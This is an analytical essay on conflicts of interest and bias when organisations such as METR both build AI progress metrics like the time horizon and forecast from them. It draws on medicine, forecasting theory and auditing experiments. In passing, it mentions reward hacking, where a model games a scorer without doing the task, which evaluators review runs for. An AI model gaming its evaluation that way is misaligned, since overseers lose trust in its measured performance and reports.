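# Incentives and conflicts of interest when one group designs and forecasts AI metrics

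## Who builds AI trend measures, who forecasts from them, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Researchers track AI progress with trend measures, which are quantities they score for successive AI models and plot against release dates to fit a line. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, seldom serves this purpose for long. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, models soon master each benchmark, somebody writes a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. A measure that spans many years of models has to be built deliberately, and only a handful of organisations attempt it. The same organisations often run the tests, fit the line and publish forecasts from it. Critics suspect that this arrangement favours trends that look faster or more consequential than the defensible alternatives would show.

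Getting from a new AI model to a published forecast takes four jobs. The first is designing the measure, which means picking the tasks, deciding how to compare machines with people, and writing the scoring rules. The others are running the measure on each model, fitting a curve to the scores, and projecting that curve into the future. All four involve design choices, meaning decisions that could defensibly have been made differently.

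### Time horizon and doubling time

The best-known trend measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with a few dozen staff. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate (50% by default), measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses expert estimates where it lacks reliable timings. Each AI model gets six attempts at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and finds the task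 length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much sooner than people do.

Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take a person fifteen minutes, half of the one-hour tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. Its time horizon is one hour, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model released 21 months later has a horizon of eight hours, the horizon has doubled three times, so the doubling time is seven months.

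The same toy example shows why some design choices affect the doubling time more than others. METR could have averaged its human timings with the arithmetic mean. One of the paper's main authors estimates, in a note that METR (2026) published in January, that this would raise the averages by about 25%. If every task lengthened by that much, the two horizons would become 1.25 and 10 hours, but their ratio would still be eight and the doubling time would not change. If an error instead doubled the human times of the long tasks alone, the later model's horizon would be 16 hours. That would make four doublings in 21 months, or one every 5.25 months.

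Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's original paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025, a horizon of about 50 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, about 200 times longer, or between seven and eight doublings away. Reaching it would take about four and a half years at seven months per doubling, but two and a half at four months. A METR author names the slope and the projected arrival at a one-month horizon, in 2030, as the most important numbers to estimate, ahead of any particular model's exact horizon. The slope has since looked steeper, and the Indian Express reported in 2026 that the horizon was doubling every three to four months.

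### Who holds which role

METR does all four jobs, so its projection for 2030 is a self-resolved forecast, meaning that METR will also measure the outcome. The other relevant groups combine the jobs differently.

| Group | Designs a measure | Runs it | Fits the trend | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes, the time horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes, by extending its own trend |
| Epoch AI | Yes, including the FrontierMath benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
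| AI Futures Project | No, relies on METR's | No | Adds its own growth assumptions | Yes, its main work |
| Developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and others) | Yes, including gauges of their own research | Yes | Some do | Some do |

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI trends. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. Developers are the companies that train AI models, and some also measure how much AI speeds up their own research.

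A group that only forecasts still has plenty of latitude. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that each doubling of the time horizon may come more easily than the one before. METR's author points out that there is little data for setting this assumption, and that the choice can move the arrival of a fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. No choice within METR's own measurement shifts a date that far. Agreement among METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project may also rest on a single set of tests. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's figures, and the AI Futures Project builds on them. The AI Futures Project's office is also one floor above METR's in a shared building.

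Cost explains much of the overlap. METR's author calls building tasks and timing people "super expensive", and says the team did the least work that would give a robust enough result. A single evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which could in theory finish in a day but take METR a week or two because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers must check for reward hacking, where a model games the scorer without doing the task. Few people can do this work. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that talent limits the organisation more than money does, and Business Standard reports that its job postings have offered up to $503,000 a year.

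Access to models is even harder for outsiders to get. Developers decide who may test a model before its release, and old models can become unavailable. When METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. One reason was that some were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026). A rival group trying to estimate its own trend back to 2019 would also lack access to those models.

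METR devised the time horizon to plot a long trend, so designing the measure and fitting the line are parts of one project. Explaining the result then falls to the same people almost by default. METR (2025) defends writing its own short summaries by arguing that others, with less context and perhaps less care, would otherwise write them. The argument is fair, but any insider could use it to justify keeping a job in-house.

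Some of these roles are easier to separate than others. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can refit the curve or forecast from it differently with fairly little effort. But it keeps many of its tasks private, so outsiders can hardly redo the earlier steps that depend on them.

### Conflict of interest and bias

The standard vocabulary for conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where doctors who test drugs often have ties to the companies that sell them. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, described conditions under which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. In a 2009 report, the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, drew on his work and defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of such undue influence (National Academies, *Principles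 for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*).

A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, and the primary interest of a group that measures AI progress is getting the measurement and the forecast right. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement and recognition. Most of these are legitimate, even desirable, within limits, but they become a problem when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. A conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so saying that a group has one describes its position and does not accuse it of wrongdoing.

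Bias is a systematic error in one direction. A conflict of interest may or may not produce it, and bias can also arise without a conflict, even when nobody wants a particular answer. For example, a METR author notes that benchmark builders mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two, and accepts that this could skew the selection of tasks.

The Institute of Medicine's committee explained that asking whether the people involved are honest is not enough, because outsiders usually cannot infer motives from many small judgments. Many research decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on several sides, and choices in designing a metric are decisions of this kind. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, adds that decision makers do not always know their own motives. Facts about grants, ties and aims can therefore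 establish a conflict but not bias. Establishing bias takes numerical evidence, such as forecast errors that lean one way or a reanalysis, which recomputes a published result from its data under other defensible choices.

Thompson also treats conflicts as more or less severe, and two of his criteria, discretion and accountability, fit trend measures closely. Discretion is limited where methods follow settled conventions, which leaves a secondary interest little room to influence the work, but the measurement of AI agents has few such conventions. Accountability means review by independent people who are able to find fault, which open code and data make easier and private tasks make harder. Thompson also warns that peer review checks individual results better than it checks the direction of a whole research programme, which matters when the doubt is about which quantity a group chose to measure.

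### Whether beliefs and reputation count

Almost everyone accepts that money can create a conflict of interest. People disagree about whether other things can, and much of the suspicion about AI forecasters concerns their beliefs and past public statements.

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue for a narrow use of the term "conflict of interest". They begin with a 2005 Scottish tobacco case in which the judge thought the cigarette company's well-paid experts were less biased than unpaid experts who had devoted their careers to the research. They worry that if every conviction counts as a conflict, conflicts will seem universal and unmanageable, and sponsors will get less attention. They offer three tests. First, a person could in theory eliminate a conflict of interest, for example by selling shares, but cannot get rid of their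 training or worldview. Second, a conflict biases results in a consistent direction, whereas a scientist can become famous on either side of a question. Third, a conflict's influence can spread well beyond one person, as a sponsor's does. Personal relationships can pass these tests in part, so the tests do not exactly separate financial from nonfinancial interests.

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that any interest can compete with a duty, so it is illogical to exclude non-financial interests by definition. They argue that beliefs and ambitions are harder to measure but no less distorting. Their starkest example is the Tuskegee study, whose researchers left African-American men with syphilis untreated to satisfy scientific curiosity. They add that financial and non-financial interests are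 hard to separate, since a promotion brings both pay and standing. An interest can also be managed without being eliminated, since a committee member can disclose a belief, or give up a vote, and still hold the belief. In a *BMJ* debate, *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?* (Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues, 2018), the legal scholar Marc Rodwin argued against them that many such interests are inherent to life and unavoidable.

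*A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of 206 articles used the wide definition, treating non-financial interests as conflicts, and 3% did not. But 45% of the articles were commentaries, letters and similar pieces, and only six discussed actual instances, so the figure reflects opinion. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) found limited evidence on whether such interests distort results, consisting of a small number of observational studies of varying quality that other researchers have rarely replicated. The evidence on financial interests is much stronger.

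Bero and Grundy's tests give mixed results for a body like METR. It could not drop its mission and remain the same organisation, which counts against calling the mission a conflict. The test of scope counts in favour, because investors, journalists and other forecasters all rely on METR's chart. The test of consistent direction is the hardest to apply. Bero and Grundy's point about fame assumes an individual who has yet to choose a side, but a group that has already published a steep trend has a consistent interest in that trend holding up.

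### Four interests and two directions

Four interests could influence the groups in the table: mission, funding, media attention and reputational investment. METR describes its mission as publishing evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and a group founded to give early warning might come to prefer alarming results. Funding includes grants, contracts and help in kind. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts free computing credits but no money from developers, while OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Evaluators' practices differ, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. METR gets media attention on a scale few nonprofits do, and The Indian Express reported that its chart has become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.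 Groups also have a reputational investment in any measure or forecast they have already put their name to.

Of the four, only funding is a conflict of interest under every definition. The other three count under the wide definition, and in practice they are hard to separate from funding, since a famous chart presumably helps a nonprofit raise money.

Critics allege bias in two directions and often conflate the two. One charge is that the measures exaggerate progress. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design is not good enough for its role as a bellwether of AI progress, and critics who make this charge tend to suspect motives of mission, publicity or reputation. The other is that evaluators go easy on developers because they need the companies' models, credits and goodwill. These critics suspect evaluators of softening risk findings, delaying reports or staying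 silent.

The charges can even conflict. A finding that a model is dangerous embarrasses its developer, so an evaluator anxious for access would tone it down, while one anxious to raise the alarm would not. A long time horizon, however, is good advertising for a developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to top each other's, according to The Indian Express. An inflated score would please the developer as well as anyone hoping to raise the alarm, so a high score alone is not evidence of one motive over the other.

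Gaps in the record are just as ambiguous. In May 2026 METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, and says that it publishes once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. A reader could instead suspect that METR withheld a score as a favour to the developer, or because the result was too unimpressive to support an exaggerated account of progress. But an evaluation takes a week or more of a small staff's time, so gaps would be expected even if neither suspicion were true.

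## What theory predicts about a forecaster who also builds the measure

Suppose a group that designs a trend measure can report a result more striking than the one it believes, by an amount s. The group gains a·s in attention or funds, where a is the reward for each unit of exaggeration. An outsider checks the result with probability p, and a check damages the group's reputation by (c/2)·s², so doubling the exaggeration quadruples the damage. The group's expected net gain is a·s − p·(c/2)·s², which is largest at s* = a/(p·c).

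The model is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have measured a, p or c for any group that tracks AI. In a made-up example, s is the percentage by which the group overstates a growth rate, a is 1, c is 0.2 and p is 50%. The group then does best by overstating the rate by 10%. If the chance of a check falls to 25%, the best overstatement doubles to 20%. Doubling the reward instead would have the same effect.

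In this model the group always gains from some shading, however small the reward, because the penalty for a tiny exaggeration is close to zero. That result comes from squaring s, and real reputations may work differently. Suppose readers also punish any proven exaggeration, even a trivial one, with a fixed loss of 20. With the other numbers unchanged, the group now does best by reporting honestly whenever the chance of a check is above about 35%. Below that level it shades as heavily as before. A modest change in scrutiny could therefore have no effect on the group's behaviour, or could switch it between heavy shading and honest reporting.

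Outsiders are also more likely to check some design choices than others. METR's curve fitting, for instance, is much easier to check than its private tasks. If a group in that position wanted a faster trend, the model implies that it would mostly bias the choice of tasks and the measurement of how long people take to do them. A reanalysis that refits the published data and finds no problem would be weak evidence that those earlier steps were unbiased.

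### Tilts that need no dishonesty

A group can also overstate a trend while believing every number it publishes. Suppose ten equally defensible analyses give growth rates that follow a bell curve around the true rate, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15% of that rate. The fastest of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so a group that reports it will overstate growth by about 23%. This is also an illustration, but an error of that size would turn a true doubling time of seven months into about 5.7 months. A milestone forecast for four and a half years away would move about ten months closer.

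Researchers can overstate growth without running all ten analyses and picking the highest result. They might run one analysis and accept it if the growth rate is at least as high as they expected. If the rate is lower, they might suspect a mistake, switch to another defensible analysis and keep whatever it shows. Each step looks like ordinary care, but they only try again when the rate is lower than expected. If their expectation equaled the true rate, they would overstate it by about 6% on average.

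These figures assume that the analyses are independent. If the ten were variants of only three, picking the fastest would overstate the rate by about 13%. Selection is also hard to detect in a single case, since a group choosing at random would pick the fastest of ten analyses one time in ten. A repeated pattern of choosing analyses at the fast end would be much harder to explain by chance.

Shared taste can also bias a measure without anyone intending it. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) looked at companies that rank AI models with hidden questions while also selling training data to the models' developers. They worry partly about financial incentives, but they also argue that such a company could favour its customers in good faith, because the same annotators write the training answers and judge the results. They simulated this with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude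 3.5 Sonnet, playing the annotators of two rival companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a third model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then both judged the two copies on about 800 new questions. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred the Claude-trained copy 49% of the time.

Bansal and Maini report a self-bias of 10.5% for Claude and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Both percentages come from the same gap of 93 votes between the two judges, so they are a single finding. The judges disagreed in the direction Bansal and Maini expected, but without a neutral judge there is no way to tell how biased each one was. AI models may also favour their own style more than human annotators would, and Bansal and Maini say they see no such effect in the real rankings of Scale AI, the company they use as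 their main example. The experiment does make it plausible that who does the work could bias the results without anyone intending it.

### Bold forecasts and cautious ones

Laster, Bennett and Geoum modelled a related problem among professional forecasters in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). In their model, all forecasters have the same information, and employers reward them for accuracy and for publicity, which is split equally among those who turn out to be right. If employers reward only accuracy, everyone predicts the average outcome. If they reward only publicity, the share of forecasters predicting each outcome matches its probability. Suppose there are 100 forecasters, with a 40% chance that the economy grows by 2% and a 10% chance that it grows by 4%. Forty will predict 2%, and ten will predict 4% even though they consider it unlikely. Each forecaster then expects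 the same amount of publicity, so nobody gains by switching.

In this model, forecasters seeking publicity move away from the consensus in both directions. When too many people make high forecasts, some do better by switching to low ones, so the average forecast stays roughly right. In twenty years of US growth forecasts, Laster and colleagues found that independent consultants, who need publicity most, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, compared with 0.37 for industrial corporations.

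They also discuss an alternative, which they call the Rolodex hypothesis after the desktop card index. A forecaster may win attention with an extreme view whether or not it proves correct, because journalists who want a reliable optimist or pessimist know whom to call. A forecaster with that incentive would lean the same way year after year. Of the two accounts, only this one would make an individual group's forecasts consistently too fast.

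Reputation can reward caution instead. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who combine common knowledge with private evidence and want to look well informed. In an invented AI example using its formulas, everyone starts from a doubling time of seven months, one forecaster's private evidence points to four, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 5.5 months, from which readers can infer that the private evidence pointed to four. But the forecaster expects the truth to lie nearer 5.5, in which case that evidence will later look poor. The forecaster would look better informed if readers thought the evidence had pointed to 5.5, and can give that impression by forecasting 6.25 months, closer to what people already believe.

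A contest that rewards only the closest forecast has the opposite effect. Most rivals' forecasts cluster near seven months, so a forecaster who wins with a number further from seven shares the prize with fewer people. When all the contestants reason this way, the forecaster in the example announces about 5.1 months. The forecaster has the same evidence in all three cases, so the announcements differ only because the rewards do.

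Two complications weaken the case for caution. If readers expect forecasters to shade their numbers cautiously, they stop taking precise figures at face value, and the forecaster can credibly convey only a rough message, such as "faster than you think". Forecasters who know they are good also have a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed forecasts tend to be further from what everyone initially expected, so a bold forecast looks like a sign of talent.

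*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the incentives of reputation and contests in one model. Forecasters report honestly only when the two exactly balance. Otherwise their forecasts are too cautious or too bold, but are not too high or too low on average. A lasting bias in one direction appears only when the model includes a reward for that direction, such as the extra business a bank may win when its analysts are optimistic about potential clients. The bias grows with the size of the reward and the quality of the forecaster's private information, and shrinks as public information improves. If anyone offered such a reward for forecasts of AI progress, it would do the most damage where the forecasting group held the best data and the public had little else to go on.

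These models assume conditions that do not hold for AI trend measures. The contest results depend on a very large number of forecasters with their own evidence, and in Laster and colleagues' model, competition keeps the average forecast honest. Only a few groups publish AI trends, and several of them rely on METR's data, so their errors may not cancel out.

The models also assume that forecasters cannot influence the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen relax this assumption for forecasts of asset prices, which move when traders read the forecasts. A group that resolves its own forecast has much more direct control, because it decides how to measure the result. Suppose a group forecast a time horizon of 16 hours for the next model, and its honest measurement is 10 hours. If it dislikes missing its forecast as much as it dislikes shading its measurement, and the penalty for each grows with the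 square of the distance, its best choice is to report 13 hours. Had it forecast 6 hours, it would report 8. Such shading makes a group's past forecasts look more accurate than they were, but it makes the trend look faster only if those forecasts were too fast.

### Influence over what the measure contains

The forecasting models leave out the choice of what to measure. Esposito and Zhang (2026) model that choice in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, for companies whose products are tested. A company can put effort into influencing the benchmark's design so that the items it is good at get more weight. It weighs that effort against the larger reward a higher score brings. In their Proposition 5, the incentive to influence the design grows with the stakes attached to the scores and with how open the design process is to influence.

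If a company's model solves 80% of coding tasks and 40% of office tasks, it scores 60% when the two kinds count equally and 70% when coding counts three times as much. Nobody has to set such weights openly. Esposito and Zhang point out that a benchmark's makers are more likely to shift them through the selection of items, by choosing which domains to include, which kinds of failure to ignore, and when to retire old questions.

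Their model fits developers that build or pay for benchmarks better than it fits an independent group, which has no product to promote. But the same reasoning applies to any group whose reward depends on the slope of a trend, which would favour tasks on which models are improving fastest. If horizons doubled three times a year on coding tasks and one and a half times on office tasks, an equal mix would give 2.25 doublings a year, and a mix weighted three to one towards coding would give about 2.6. A heavy share of coding tasks would not prove that anyone wanted a faster trend, since coding tasks are also easier to score automatically.

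Proposition 5 follows almost directly from its assumptions. If a company gains from a higher score and can raise the score by lobbying the designers, it will want to lobby them. The proof establishes this motive and identifies two things that strengthen it, but it doesn't show how far companies act on it, which is an empirical question.

The same paper gives a reason to expect poor measures even when nobody is trying to influence them. Benchmark makers receive only part of the value a good benchmark creates, because regulators, researchers and customers use the results without paying for them. So the makers spend too little on quality. The resulting errors could fall in any direction, so weak methods alone are not a sign of capture.

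Esposito and Zhang's treatment of openness also complicates the shading model, in which the obvious remedy is to raise the chance of an outside check. Publishing every task would do that, but published tasks leak into the data that developers train on, and scores rise without any gain in ability. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live items secret while being open about procedures, such as who writes the items and how the group tests for leaks. Keeping tasks private is good practice, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest group to avoid outside checks.

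### Which way each interest pushes

A group whose mission is to warn about AI has reason to prefer overstating progress to understating it, if it thinks a missed warning is worse than a false alarm. Suppose it considers understating the growth rate three times as bad as overstating it by the same amount. Its best single forecast is then one it thinks has a 75% chance of being too high. If its uncertainty has a standard deviation of 15%, that forecast is about 10% above its middle estimate. This is honest if the group explains what the number means, but readers who mistake it for a middle estimate will expect faster progress than the group does.

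The same mission can also have the opposite effect. A group that expects to issue more warnings has reason to avoid false alarms, because a false alarm would make people less likely to believe the next warning. It might also worry that impressive results encourage developers to race each other, and so prefer to play them down.

Funding pushes a group toward whatever its funder wants. Donors who fear rapid progress could reward evidence of it, though they could equally value a group's reputation for getting things right. A developer wants high scores but findings of little danger.

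Makers of benchmarks can also gain from a test that current models fail. Esposito and Zhang argue that the most informative questions are those near the limit of what the best models can do, and that only scarce and expensive experts can write them. A very low score at launch therefore advertises the benchmark's quality. At first, the score looks like evidence that AI is less capable than people think, but it also leaves the most room for improvement, so later gains can look dramatic.

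Surprising results attract media attention. A steep trend is news when most people expect slow progress, and a slowdown is news once they expect fast progress. Critics of a famous trend therefore also have an incentive to exaggerate its flaws. A forecaster's incentives also depend on who reads the forecast. The abstract of the 1999 paper by Laster and colleagues distinguishes intensive users of forecasts, who monitor forecasters closely, from occasional users, who flock to whoever did best last time. METR's chart has both kinds of reader, since researchers examine its data while investors and journalists mostly see the line. Skewing the result might please the occasional readers, but the intensive ones could expose it.

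A group's reputation gives it a reason to favour what it has already published, but repeated scrutiny weakens this bias. In the shading model, a 25% chance of a check led the group to overstate its growth rate by 20%. Suppose instead that it collects its reward at once but faces a 25% chance of a check in each of the next four years, and incurs the penalty if at least one check happens. The chance of at least one check is 68%, and the group's best overstatement falls to about 7%. A group that has to defend the same measure every few months should therefore be more careful than one that publishes a single forecast, provided that outsiders do check.

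### Why the models cannot give the size or the sign

Three of the four interests could plausibly pull in either direction, and the direction of the fourth, reputation, depends on what the group said earlier. Knowing which pull is stronger would require knowing the rewards and penalties, and there is no common unit for comparing a newspaper story, a grant and a loss of trust. How people respond to such incentives is also uncertain. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation theory in a laboratory. Their subjects behaved partly as the theory predicts, but also in two ways that it does not predict.

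A forecaster's record is not enough on its own to reveal their motives. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that the standard tests of whether forecasters are rational have little power to separate an irrational forecaster from one who considers errors in one direction worse. A run of forecasts that overestimated the pace of progress could therefore reflect poor judgment or a deliberate preference for early warning. An accurate record is ambiguous too, because in the model of Marinovic and colleagues, a forecaster whose opposing incentives happen to cancel reports honestly. A group could therefore have a serious conflict of interest and still show no bias.

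## Evidence from auditing, medicine and economics on interests and results

Theory alone does not show how strongly these interests affect results. Researchers in other fields have measured the effects of comparable interests, and in one case they randomised the conflict of interest.

### Auditors who worked for the plants they audited

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant has hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably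 not taking all the measurements. Under the rules, audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. In practice, the regulator gave the reports only a cursory look because it assumed they were wrong.

Duflo and colleagues persuaded the regulator to try a different auditing system at 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other 240 plants kept the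 old system. Late in the experiment the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% of plants above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, when about 56% really were. Under the new system, they reported about 67%, when about 62% really were, so the overstatement fell from 29 percentage points to about five. The plants also began to pollute less, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports.

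Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, the same firm still reported more truthfully at the plants where it could not lose the client, so the difference did not come from better auditors joining the new scheme. This is good experimental support for the Institute of Medicine's view that asking whether people are honest is not enough.

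The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which ones mattered. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because checks alone would be weak if auditors still won business through a reputation for leniency, and assigning auditors at random would not help if the fee did not cover the work. They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. That fits the shading model, in which the chance of a check sets the limit on exaggeration.

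Some of the auditors' errors did not favour anyone. The colleges found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because writing down a figure just below the limit took less effort than measuring. Saving effort and pleasing a client can produce the same errors, and an outsider who finds an error in an AI measure will also have trouble telling which caused it.

An AI company that hires an evaluator to test its own model before release is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant. It chooses the assessor, can choose another next time, and cares which side of a danger threshold the result falls on. The comparison fits METR's time horizon less well, since METR takes no money from developers and the metric has no threshold that a result must stay under. But METR depends on developers for early access to models, and a developer could withdraw that access much as a plant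 could drop an auditor.

The experiment's repeated readings would carry over best to AI metrics. A second organisation could time its own engineers on a random fifth of METR's tasks, which would cost far less than building a rival measure. METR would have to agree, because the second organisation would need to see private tasks.

Duflo and colleagues also cite two comparisons from credit rating, where the companies that issue debt usually pay for the ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither comparison was randomised,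 but comparing ratings of the same company removes many other explanations. Anyone can make a similar comparison in AI between a developer's benchmark score for a model and an independent group's score for the same model.

### How far results spread without a conflict

The Gujarat auditors had an incentive to please their clients. Researchers with no client can also reach very different answers from the same data, and this normal variation makes bias harder to detect.

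In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Every team received the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees and chose its own statistical method. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.5 means the odds of a red card are 50% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not.

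The full range somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise, with margins of error reaching about 11 and 79, and the other 27 lay between 0.89 and 1.71. Even so, a newspaper that commissioned one of these teams at random would have had a 69% chance of reporting an effect, and would otherwise have reported none.

Those teams had little reason to want a particular answer, since they knew that other analysts would see their work and that Silberzahn and colleagues would publish it whatever it showed. More expert teams disagreed with each other as much as less expert ones did. Other analysts also rated each team's method, and their ratings did not predict the size of the effect the team reported. Asking experts whether a trend measure's methods look sensible may therefore be a poor way to judge it, because they may approve of several methods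 that give quite different trends.

Results can vary even more when the question is vaguer. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and the teams' recorded design choices explained very little of the variation. Brain imaging has the same problem. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the scans in the same way.

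Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the immigration teams were testing several hypotheses. The data contained two basic measures of immigration and six of support for government action, on matters as different as pensions, housing and jobs. Teams that combined these measures differently did not necessarily disagree. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, accepted that careful definitions matter, but said they had deliberately copied the common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that might suit it.

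The same applies to measuring AI progress. A time horizon, a mathematics score and the share of a company's code that AI writes are different quantities that can grow at different rates, so two groups that publish different trends may both be right.

The teams in these experiments also started from data that somebody else had collected. A group that builds a trend measure must first choose the tasks and time people doing them, so results would probably vary more among independent groups. The margin of error for a doubling time normally covers chance variation under one group's choices, but not the variation that would appear if other groups made the choices. Nobody appears to have asked a few dozen teams to build a time horizon from scratch, so outsiders cannot tell whether a published trend is in the middle of the range such teams would produce or at the fast end.

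### Whether researchers' views predict their findings

Before analysing any data, participants in the immigration experiment said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used those answers to examine whether the teams' results tended to match their views. Their data covered 158 researchers in 71 teams, who estimated 1,253 statistical models.

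The raw differences were small. The average estimated effect of immigration on support for social programmes was 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. The difference was clearer in the share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant, which was 11.9% for the opposing teams and 2.8% for the favourable teams. Once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines, skills, experience and team size, the gap between the favourable and opposing teams grew to 0.085, enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd.

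Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of the gap to five design choices, including whether to measure immigration as the foreign-born share of the population or as yearly net arrivals, which countries to include, and whether to use the latest survey. No single choice made much difference, but certain combinations did, and only the most committed teams used the combinations that gave the most extreme results. Other participants graded descriptions of the methods without seeing the findings, and on average they gave both committed camps lower marks than the moderates. If this is right, a critic who changes METR's choices one at a time and finds that each makes little difference has not ruled out bias, since the small effects could add up.

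Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that Borjas and Breznau's finding depends on how the original analysis sorted teams into disciplines. The analysis adjusts for discipline by comparing teams within the same category, so a team alone in its category effectively drops out. This happened to four teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines to bring those teams back, the link between ideology and results was no longer statistically significant. They also consider it suspicious that the link was barely visible in the raw data and appeared only after the adjustment.

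According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis and found no detectable effect of ideology in 81. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. But Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and found an effect in 88% of them, using a somewhat looser standard of significance. Both teams used the same data and tested every version they considered reasonable, yet they reached opposite conclusions.

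In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that they made a coding error in their original study and stand by its conclusions. In a second version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with all of them. They suspect that this record is a sign of bias. It might be, but people who check other people's work also tend to pick studies that already look doubtful, which would produce the same record. The same ambiguity will apply to anyone who regularly criticises AI trends.

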